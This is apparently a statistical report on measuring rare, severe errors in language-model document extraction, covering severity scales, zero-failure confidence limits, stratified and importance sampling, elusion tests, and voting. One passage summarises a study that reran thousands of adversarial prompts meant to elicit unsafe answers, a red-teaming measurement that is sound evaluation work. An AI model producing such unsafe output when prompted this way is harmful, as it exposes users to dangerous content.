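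This case did include human review, but the reviewer had no power to change the outcome. The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose explanation showed no connection to DEI, and Fox and a colleague refused. McDonald later testified that he disagreed with several of the labels.

Even so, a more accurate classifier might have saved few grants. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 grants from the previous administration. One NEH official testified that the DOGE staff made clear they were targeting any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Those objections would apply even if ChatGPT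 had labelled every grant correctly. McMahon also blocked the government from carrying out the terminations, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

The same decision cost people very different amounts. A biographer who had already received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant lost the remaining $10,000, while a professor whose $60,000 grant had not yet started lost all of it.

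### Equal error rates with different severity

These cases show that serious errors happen, but not whether models with the same error rate can differ in how many they make. Three experiments, one each on factual questions, data analysis and document editing, offer evidence on how severity varies, though none of them measures extraction.

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models and scored each error's severity from 0.5 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores about 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, and an answer built around the wrong law 3. A largely invented answer, such as one citing a court case that doesn't exist, scores 4. Other language models did most of the documented scoring.

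Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, log₁₀ N = a − b × m, where N is the number of errors with severity m or higher. The slope b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, errors of severity 3 or higher are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or higher. A smaller b means a larger share of the errors are severe.

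Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates less than five percentage points apart but 95% confidence intervals for b that did not overlap. That count uses human scoring, and it drops to 31 when language models are the judges. The lower figure is safer to use because Wang says little about the human scores behind the figure of 85. Wang does describe a study in which three people rated 519 answers from 15 models, but the figure of 85 is based on a much larger set of scores.

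The main example is also less convincing than it looks. Wang highlights DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which have the same error rate but very different slopes. A table of the errors themselves, scored by language models on 4,000 of the questions, shows hardly any difference at severity 3, the level that Wang calls catastrophic:

| Model | Error rate | Slope b | Errors of severity 2.5 or higher, per million answers | Errors of severity 3 or higher, per million answers |
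|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.66 | 11,028 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.12 | 18,291 | 4,260 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.00 | 25,000 | 9,750 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.05 | 10,755 | 3,252 |

DeepSeek made no more catastrophic errors than Ministral and fewer errors of severity 2.5 or higher, even though its slope suggests that its errors are more often severe. One likely reason is that Wang fits the slope to different parts of the scale for different models. In the results for all 10,000 questions, DeepSeek's slope covers all its errors, while Ministral's covers only those of severity 2.5 or higher.

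Llama and Qwen are a better example. Their slopes and error rates are similar, but Llama made three times as many catastrophic errors. Wang also compared catastrophic error counts directly and found significant differences in 58 pairs with similar error rates, after correcting for multiple comparisons. This comparison supports the central claim without relying on b.

Several tests with pass marks that Wang had set in advance failed:

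| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do models keep their ranking if the nine levels, including zero, become seven or five? | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.43 with seven, 0.16 with five |
| Do they keep it after a correction for judges who score too harshly? | Correlation above 0.85 | 0.847 |
| Do errors on easy questions predict which models make the most catastrophic errors on hard ones? | Correlation of at least 0.75 | 0.44 |
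| Is the predicted number within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number? | At least 65% of models | 19% |

The second test failed narrowly, and the others failed clearly. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models, so a firm can't safely use the small errors in an easy test to estimate how many severe errors to expect on harder material. Wang's finding that larger models have relatively more severe errors also depends on which part of the scale the slope covers, and the relationship reverses when a different part is used.

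### When a few failures do most of the damage

In the experiment by Perrett and colleagues, the variation was between scripts written by a single model. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition, in which each entrant wrote one script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Of the model's 20 scripts, three didn't run. Two of the others were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, and three more had typical errors of about 3, 1,160 and 2,573 standard deviations. For comparison, statisticians usually consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

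The worst script did well on one of the competition's measures because its 95% uncertainty intervals contained the true answer close to 95% of the time, the ideal rate. They did so only because they were billions of standard deviations wide.

The five worst scripts implemented a method from scratch, while all eight that performed reasonably well used an existing software package for the difficult statistics. A user who knew this could require the package and avoid many of the failures. Twenty attempts is also a small sample, and five failures is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

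The largest errors were not necessarily the most dangerous. Anyone who saw a result of 100 billion standard deviations would know it was wrong, and an automatic range check would reject it. A result that is wrong by three standard deviations could more easily be missed at a quick look. Likewise, $34 million is plausible for a single government contract, even though it is absurd for 1,100 of them.

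Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, found a similar concentration of damage in document editing. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. A model edits a document and then gets an instruction to undo the edit. For example, it splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. The researchers ran 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and scored how much of the document was still intact.

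They defined a critical failure as a loss of at least 10 points out of 100 in one round trip. Such failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage, and for more than that in most models. These are the results for the three best models and one older one:

| Model | Average score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one critical failure | Share of damage from critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
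| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

Gemini had no critical failure in 62% of its runs. In the remaining runs, critical failures caused an average loss of roughly 43 points per run. Its overall average of 80.9 therefore does not mean that a typical document lost about a fifth of its content. A user who tried Gemini on two or three documents could easily see only good results.

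Laban and colleagues note that the better models had critical failures later and less often, but were no more successful at avoiding small errors. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it. Alterations are probably harder to notice, because an altered document may look complete.

The 80% figure should not be applied to extraction. In DELEGATE-52, the model changes the document directly, and each edit starts from the output of the last one, so errors build up. Extraction leaves the source intact, so a clerk who suspects an error can check the original. The scores also measure how much of a document changed, not how much the change would harm its owner. Newer models have replaced all three leaders in the table.

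### The objection that severity is subjective

Weighting errors by their cost requires someone to decide how bad each error is, and people may disagree. In Wang's study, the agreement between individual human raters was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging three raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.85. For the language models used as judges, the figures were 0.37 for one judge and 0.55 for the average of two. A person checked 340 answers that the judges had scored as moderate errors and found that a third were correct or nearly correct. Some differed from the reference answer only in using "emperor" instead of "king".

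The objection is strongest against fine distinctions. A pilot study found that raters could reliably distinguish only six of Wang's nine levels, but the ranking of models did not hold when the scale had seven levels. The ranking therefore depends on finer distinctions than people can reliably make.

Some findings also follow partly from how the scale defines severity. Wang reports that fabrications are the most common kind of high-severity error, at 39%, but only fabrications can be rated at the two highest levels.

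A general scale also can't account for how people will use the answer. One wrong digit in a bank account number would rank near the bottom of Wang's scale, as a small inaccuracy in an otherwise correct record, but it could send a payment to a stranger. An invented book title would rank at the top, even if it were in a notes field that nobody reads. The VA's wrong contract values would matter a lot if officials used them to decide what to cut first, but very little if they looked up the real amounts.

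Errors are still worth grading, but for a particular use. In its test on research papers, the UK Health Security Agency graded errors by whether they would damage the review that the data was for. A firm can do the same for invoices by estimating what a wrong total, date or account number would cost. It should make these estimates before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a system.

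Using the average error rate is also a judgement about severity, because it counts every error as equally serious. Even a rough estimate of the costs of different errors would be more accurate.

Rough estimates are often enough to choose between systems. System B is more expensive than System A if its wrong payment costs more than $16,020. A manager who expects to recover none of the $1,000,000 and one who expects to recover $950,000 should both choose A, because even a $50,000 loss is above that threshold. If one manager estimated a loss above $16,020 and the other a loss below it, the choice would depend on whose estimate was better, which can't be determined from the error counts.

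It is hard to put a dollar value on some harms, such as a veteran losing access to benefits or a government agency violating someone's constitutional rights. An evaluator can still count the errors that cause such harms separately, without deciding how many $20 corrections would be equally bad.

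## Where rare failures hide and how to estimate their rate

Evaluators can count the most harmful errors separately only if the test contains some, and most tests are too small to contain any. Evaluators can't estimate the rate of these errors from the small errors either, since Wang tried this and failed. A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit is often much higher than people expect.

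### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails on each document with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* documents without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

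*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* documents are checked and none contains an error, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, the exact limit is better. It is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. For ten documents without errors, the rule gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%.

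If a test on *n* documents finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A test on 300 documents with no failures therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, a firm needs about 300,000 documents with no failures. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. A single failure in the test raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 documents.

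How much a given limit matters depends on volume. If a system fails with probability *q* on each document, the chance of at least one failure in *N* documents is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. For System B's wrong payment, with *q* at 1 in 100,000 and *N* at 100,000, that is 63%. The table applies the same formula to a firm that processes 100,000 documents a year, assuming the true failure rate is at the upper limit:

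| Clean documents in the test | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures expected per year at that limit | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 63% |

To be 95% confident of averaging less than one failure a year, the firm has to test three years' worth of documents and find no failures. Few firms would do that, since checking every document for a year would be less work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and describes plain random sampling as infeasible at those rates.

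### Why the upper limit is a poor estimate

Using the upper limit as the failure rate can greatly overstate the expected loss. Suppose a firm tests 300 invoices, finds no wrong payments of $1,000,000, and puts the upper limit of 1% into the expected-loss formula. For 100,000 invoices, the formula gives 1,000 wrong payments and a loss of $1 billion, an implausible estimate. An equally good system tested on 3,000 invoices, also with no such payments, would appear ten times safer only because its test was larger.

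*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits in this way can lead to poor decisions later. Drug regulators have had a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

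The alternative is to start from a prior, a statement of which failure rates seemed plausible before the test, and update it. An evaluator who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely will estimate a rate of 1 in 302 after 300 documents without a failure. Another might start from an expected rate of 1 in 10,000, with about as much confidence as 10,000 earlier documents would justify. After the same test, that evaluator's estimate is 1 in 10,300. The two estimates differ by a factor of 34 because the evaluators started from different priors. If the second evaluator has good evidence for the 1 in 10,000, such as records from a similar system, that estimate is better. If the 1 in 10,000 is a guess, the 300 documents provide almost no check on it.

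A clean result also depends on how carefully people looked for failures, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out about drug trials. If the checker notices only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate from 300 documents rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the reference answers contain the same mistake as the model, as they might in micro1's test, testing more documents will not reveal it.

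### When errors come in clusters

The rule of three applies to independent trials, but errors often cluster within documents. Checking 20 fields in each of 300 documents therefore gives less information than checking 6,000 unrelated fields.

Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. For *n* documents with *m* fields each, it is:

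effective sample size = *n* × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. It is 0 if an error in one field makes errors in the others no more likely, and 1 if the fields in a document are always all right or all wrong. With a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 6,000 fields are worth about 900:

| Correlation within documents | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the field error rate if no errors appear |
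|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 2,069 | 0.14% |
| 0.3 | 896 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

The limits in the last column are approximate, because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no errors. A test with no errors also can't show how strongly errors are correlated, so ρ has to come from earlier data. A firm without such data can avoid the problem by counting documents. If all 300 are free of errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of documents contain one.

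Even documents may not be independent. Suppose the 300 invoices come from 12 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the firm is checking for a failure that certain layouts trigger every time. The firm then has only 12 independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of layouts that trigger the failure is 22%. Adding more invoices from the same 12 suppliers doesn't lower the limit.

### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

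An evaluator who has some idea where failures occur can find many more of them with a small test. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the documents into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's error rate by its share of all documents.

Suppose 1% of a firm's invoices are credit notes, which reduce what the customer owes, and the system treats one credit note in ten as a bill. It makes no other serious errors, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 invoices will contain about ten credit notes and one failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains no failure. If the evaluator instead tests 500 credit notes and 500 other invoices, the system will misread about 50 of the credit notes. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all invoices gives an estimate of 10% × 1% + 0% × 99% = 0.1%, with a standard error of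 about 0.013 percentage points. A random sample would need about 55,000 invoices to give the same precision.

Sampling by group also prevents an error-free overall result from hiding how little the evaluator knows about a small group. The rule of three applies to each group separately. A random test of 300 invoices would contain about three credit notes, and if the system extracted all three correctly, it could still be failing on as many as 63% of credit notes.

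When the total sample size is fixed, oversampling one group leaves a smaller sample of the others. To estimate the overall failure rate most precisely, the evaluator should sample each group in proportion to its share of documents multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's failure rate. For example, if credit notes are 1% of invoices and fail 10% of the time, while other invoices fail 0.01% of the time, about 23% of the sample should be credit notes. The evaluator can only guess these failure rates before the test. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the sampling within each group is random and each group's result is weighted by its true share of documents.

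### Finding the failure-prone inputs automatically

To use stratified sampling, someone must first identify the types of input that might be risky, such as credit notes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds risky inputs automatically. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 attempts. Kim and colleagues calculate that random sampling would take about ten million attempts to estimate such a failure rate with a standard error of one in a million.

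The method was tested on arithmetic word problems with blanks for names and numbers. Varying the blanks gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures were heavily concentrated in versions with particular numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B came when the number for cups of water in the ratio was 1. The model would then convert cups to teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

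The method works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems with every value in every blank equally likely, and record which ones the model gets wrong.
2. For each blank, work out how common each value is among the failures.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies and draw another batch. Do this for ten rounds, correcting each time for values that are already oversampled.
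4. Mix the resulting probabilities with the original equal ones, so that every problem still has some chance of selection.
5. Sample from this mixture, and multiply each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its new one.

The last step is called importance sampling. If *P*(*z*) is the original probability of problem *z*, *Q*(*z*) is its new probability, and *f*(*z*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from *M* problems is:

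(1/*M*) × Σ *f*(*z*) × *P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*)

If the new distribution makes an input 50 times as likely to come up, a failure on that input counts for a fiftieth as much. The two changes cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased. This works only if the new distribution can produce every input on which the model might fail, which is why step 4 is needed.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer attempts than random sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. The gain varied enormously, however. Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong. Some of their results, with 10% of the original distribution mixed in:

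| Model and problem template | Gain, vote of 4 answers | Gain, vote of 8 answers | Gain, vote of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1× | 2.8× | 156.2× |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.1× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.7× | 6.5× | 16.4× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 5 | 2.2× | 3.7× | 6.9× |

Voting removes most of the random errors, and the remaining errors are concentrated on a few inputs, where the method can find them. A firm that runs each document once should expect a much smaller gain, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting. The published gains also come from the best of several batch sizes, whereas a firm would have to choose its batch size in advance.

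Despite the paper's title, most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues estimated precisely were between about 0.01% and 0.1%, or three to four nines of reliability. They excluded combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures. Their search needs a failure to learn from before it can start. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten batches of 500 have only a 5% chance of producing one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes the same weakness in another method that searches over inputs. For the rarest events, that method often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero, which a careless reader could mistake for a good result.

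The results show that nearly perfect scores can hide real differences. On one problem template, GPT-OSS-20B failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen 0.061%, more than twice as often. On a 1,000-question test, each would most likely score 100%.

Nobody has shown that the method works as well on documents. All three models are small, and the word problems have a known list of blanks with known probabilities. For invoices, an evaluator would have to write that list, with items such as currency, number format, layout and number of pages, and know how common each combination is, because the reweighting uses those frequencies. Generated invoices may also lack the oddities that cause errors in real ones, such as a coffee stain over the total. Still, the finding that failures concentrate on a few inputs fits what happened with business documents, where one missed note about a restatement made 308 values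 wrong.

Other researchers have applied related methods to rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 answers per question gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) regularly shift sampling effort, while the model is writing, towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in a failure. This avoids learning a new sampling distribution, but it relies on the model's internal activity, which a firm usually can't see if it rents a model from a provider.

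### Failures that appear only on repetition

A model can give different answers to the same input, so it may later fail on an input it once handled correctly. If it fails on a given document 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that five runs will all be correct, and still a 22% chance that 150 runs will be.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many such inputs a short test misses. They gave two small open models 5,694 prompts that try to get a model to produce something unsafe. They ran each prompt five times, then 150 times in a separate test:

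| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The short test measured the average almost perfectly but missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and more than two-thirds of those on which Gemma could fail.

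The language model that judged the answers agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200, so some of these hidden failures may be its mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will flag 14% of completely safe prompts at least once in 150 runs. Of the prompts that passed the short test, 16% failed the long one for Qwen, compared with only 3.8% for Gemma. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of Qwen's failures, unless the judge was much less accurate on Qwen's answers.

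Running every prompt 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which of the apparently safe prompts deserved more runs. They trained a simple statistical model on the wording of the prompts and the results of the five runs. For Qwen, 41% of the prompts it ranked in the riskiest tenth later failed, about 2.5 times the average. For Gemma, 7% did, or 1.9 times the average. Simply choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked nearly as well, at 2.4 times the average for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma. An evaluator can do this without special software, for example by rerunning the invoices that most resemble one the system got wrong.

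Running a model repeatedly on the same document helps find the causes of failures, but it is an inefficient way to estimate how often they happen. Ten runs on one invoice share its layout and difficulties, so their results are correlated, like those for fields in the same document. If checking takes the same effort, 3,000 invoices run once give a better estimate of the average failure rate than 300 invoices run ten times. A systematic error also recurs on every run, so a checker who misses it in the first run will probably miss it in the next nine.

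*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated attempts with small changes to the input. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The strictest score counts a family as passed only if the model answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts.

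The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. On the strict score, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer. All five scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they could answer every question but didn't do so every time.

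About 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Misjudged positions matter for extraction because a model that reads a table from an image has to keep track of which row a number is in.

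Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so these percentages do not show how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions. The gap between the single-try score and the strict score is more informative, since both come from the same questions. Models tend to get variants of one question right or wrong together, so Kelly and colleagues based the confidence intervals on the spread of scores across 10,000 random resamples of whole families rather than single questions.

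### Sampling the discarded pile

When a model flags critical records and people read only those, the critical records it misses go unnoticed because nobody reads the unflagged ones. Lawyers have long had this problem. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read in full, so software selects which ones people will see.

The usual check is an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the discarded documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Courts sometimes require this test. In a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, documented on FindLaw, a court ordered Deal Genius in January 2023 to sample the documents that some of O2COOL's search queries had not matched.

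*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the selected documents can't put any useful limit on how many relevant documents the system missed. Two collections could have identical selected piles even if one discarded pile contains nothing relevant and the other contains thousands of relevant documents. The paper also proves that to rule out *m* or more missed documents in a discarded pile of *N*₀, any valid method has to check a number of discarded documents on the order of *N*₀/*m*. A simple random sample in which no missed documents are found needs about 3*N*₀/*m*, so no other design can do much better.

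Checking the values a model returned can't reveal the ones it left out, such as the table rows that GPT-5.5 missed in micro1's test. To find omissions, an evaluator has to go to the source documents, for example by looking up a random sample of the fields the model left blank.

Elusion tests are popular partly because relevant documents are often rare. ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, explains in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* that a random sample of the whole collection then contains too few relevant documents to estimate recall. In Cormack and Grossman's *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), an expert read 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant ones, of which a generative AI tool had selected 64. Its estimated recall was therefore 87.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 77.9% to 94.2%, because the estimate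 rests on only the 73 relevant documents. If only one document in 1,000 had been relevant, the expert would have had to read about 73,000 to estimate recall as precisely.

People often miss this when they choose a sample size. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for quoting the margin of error for the whole sample as if it applied to recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the industry on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin is for the worst case, when half the pile is relevant. At an elusion of 1%, the margin is about 0.4 points, which is still about 4,000 documents either way in a pile of a million.

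Elusion can also be low when recall is terrible. In the earlier example with 1,000 critical records in a million, a classifier that flags nothing misses all of the critical records, but its elusion is only 0.1%. A sample of 300 from its discarded pile would contain no critical records 74% of the time.

The first classifier in that example found 990 of the 1,000 critical records and discarded 989,020 records. Suppose people have read every record it flagged, so the 990 are known. If they then check a random sample of 3,000 discarded records and find no critical ones, they can be 95% confident that the classifier missed fewer than about 990. At that confidence level, they can conclude only that recall is above about 50%, though it is actually 99%. To conclude that recall is above 90%, they would need to check about 27,000 discarded records and find no critical ones.

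In legal work, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents reviewers accepted and those they rejected, as well as the discarded pile, because an elusion test, which samples only the discarded pile, can overestimate recall. Reviewers may accept irrelevant documents, which inflates the number found, or reject relevant ones, which an elusion test never counts as missed. Such mistakes are common. In Cormack and Grossman's example, the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the first reviewers had called relevant. Some of those rejections reflect reasonable disagreement about what counts as relevant, so the recall figures depend heavily on whose judgement the evaluator uses.

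### When the system or the documents change

All these limits assume that the system stays the same and that new documents resemble the ones in the test. Firms usually break the first assumption. They test, find a failure, change the prompt and test again until the result is clean. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and none of the changes affects it. A single test of 300 documents has a 5% chance of being clean, but ten such tests have a 40% chance of including at least one clean result. The firm would then wrongly conclude that its last change had worked.

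Lewis and colleagues show that a common way of ending a legal review has the same flaw. The team estimates recall after each batch and stops as soon as the estimate reaches the target. In the paper's simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, the true recall when the team stops averages only about 45%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require the team to choose the system, or a short list of candidates, before anyone looks at the final test labels. By the same logic, a test result no longer applies once the provider replaces the model.

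Changes in the documents are harder to handle because the firm may not notice them. A random sample can represent only the documents that existed when the evaluator drew it. If a new kind of document makes up a share *s* of the workload after launch, and the system fails on it at a rate *f*, the overall failure rate becomes (1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *f*, where *p* is the old rate. The test contained none of these new documents, so *f* could be anything from 0 to 100%.

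Even a very large test doesn't limit the failure rate on kinds of input it didn't include. Suppose a firm has tested its system on 300,000 invoices without a failure, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 100,000. It then takes on a supplier whose invoices use an unfamiliar layout. These invoices make up 0.5% of the total, and the system fails on a fifth of them. The firm now has about 100 failures per 100,000 invoices, 100 times the earlier limit.

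An evaluator can test the effect of some changes in advance by altering documents, for example by swapping date formats or adding pages. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a way to certify performance under such changes, but only those the evaluator has specified beforehand. Cormack and Grossman give two other reasons why a good result may not carry over to other documents. The 45,004 documents in their example were a non-random subset of a collection of 1.4 million, so the share of relevant documents may differ in the rest. The documents also came from the widely reported litigation over opioid painkillers, so the result may not hold for a case with less press coverage.

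After launch, a firm can keep checking random samples, but small samples are slow to reveal a rare problem. In the example with the new supplier, the overall failure rate has risen to about 0.1%, so a monthly check of 300 random invoices has only a 26% chance of including a failure. Checking 300 of the new supplier's invoices would reveal the problem almost immediately, provided someone has noticed that those invoices are different.

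## Catching errors with second readings, confidence scores and human review

An organisation can estimate how often its system fails by checking a sample of the output, but this corrects only the errors in the sample. To catch errors in everyday use, organisations check the model's output before it enters the database. The main methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are rule checks, repeated runs, a second model, confidence scores and human review.

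### Rule checks

A rule check is a short program that tests whether a value is possible and consistent with the other values in the record. It takes almost no computing power and always returns the same result for the same record.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The date exists | 31 February | The due date in the invoice date field |
| The lines add up to the total | A wrong digit in the total | Two line amounts swapped |
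| The invoice date is not after the due date | Invoice date of 4 May, due date of 4 April | The due date in both fields |
| The value occurs in the source | An invented birth date | A real date from the wrong part of the page |
| No value is suspiciously common | $34 million for 1,100 contracts | A wrong value that occurs once |

The source check is the most useful check against fabrication. OpenSanctions, which compiles data on sanctioned people and companies, gives an example of a record in which the model invented a person's birth date and birthplace. A source check would have rejected both. But it would accept a name from which the model had dropped "jr", because the rest of the name is in the text, even though the record might then refer to the person's father. It would also accept "An unnamed individual", a phrase that a model copied into a name field.

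The source check also misses omissions, because a blank field contains nothing to look up. A rule that forbids blanks works for invoice dates, which every invoice should have, but not for purchase order numbers, which some invoices lack.

Extracting another field sometimes makes a new check possible. On invoice 1042, the model returned the due date, 4 April, as the invoice date. If the customer also extracts the due date and knows that this supplier allows 30 days for payment, software can check that the two dates are 30 days apart. Here they would be the same, so the record would fail the check.

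Rules also reject correct values. A page may say "5 March" where the database needs 2026-03-05, so the source check has to recognise every common way of writing a date. Someone has to review the false alarms, and people will probably soon switch off a rule that raises too many.

### Repeated runs and voting

A firm can run the same model several times on each document and keep the most common answer. This removes errors that come and go, but leaves systematic errors in place. The table shows the chance that a vote gives the wrong value, assuming that the runs are independent and that every wrong run returns the same wrong value:

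| Chance of error in one run | After a vote of three | After a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a model gets a field wrong more than half the time, voting makes the error more likely. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer can then win without a majority.

Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that step-by-step reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The study tested two open Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. Each model answered every problem in three mathematics sets and two multiple-choice sets eight times. With the larger model on one mathematics set, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 30% of the time without reasoning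 and 49% with it. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons.

Reasoning is still worth using because it makes the model wrong less often. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On the mathematics set where Althoubi compared eight model set-ups, voting among eight answers removed only about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning.

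Some errors recur every time a model answers the same question. Althoubi describes a 2025 study in which Tan and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered with the same error in all fifteen samples. They tested a detector that treats disagreement between answers as a sign of error, and measured it by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on those that were the same in every sample.

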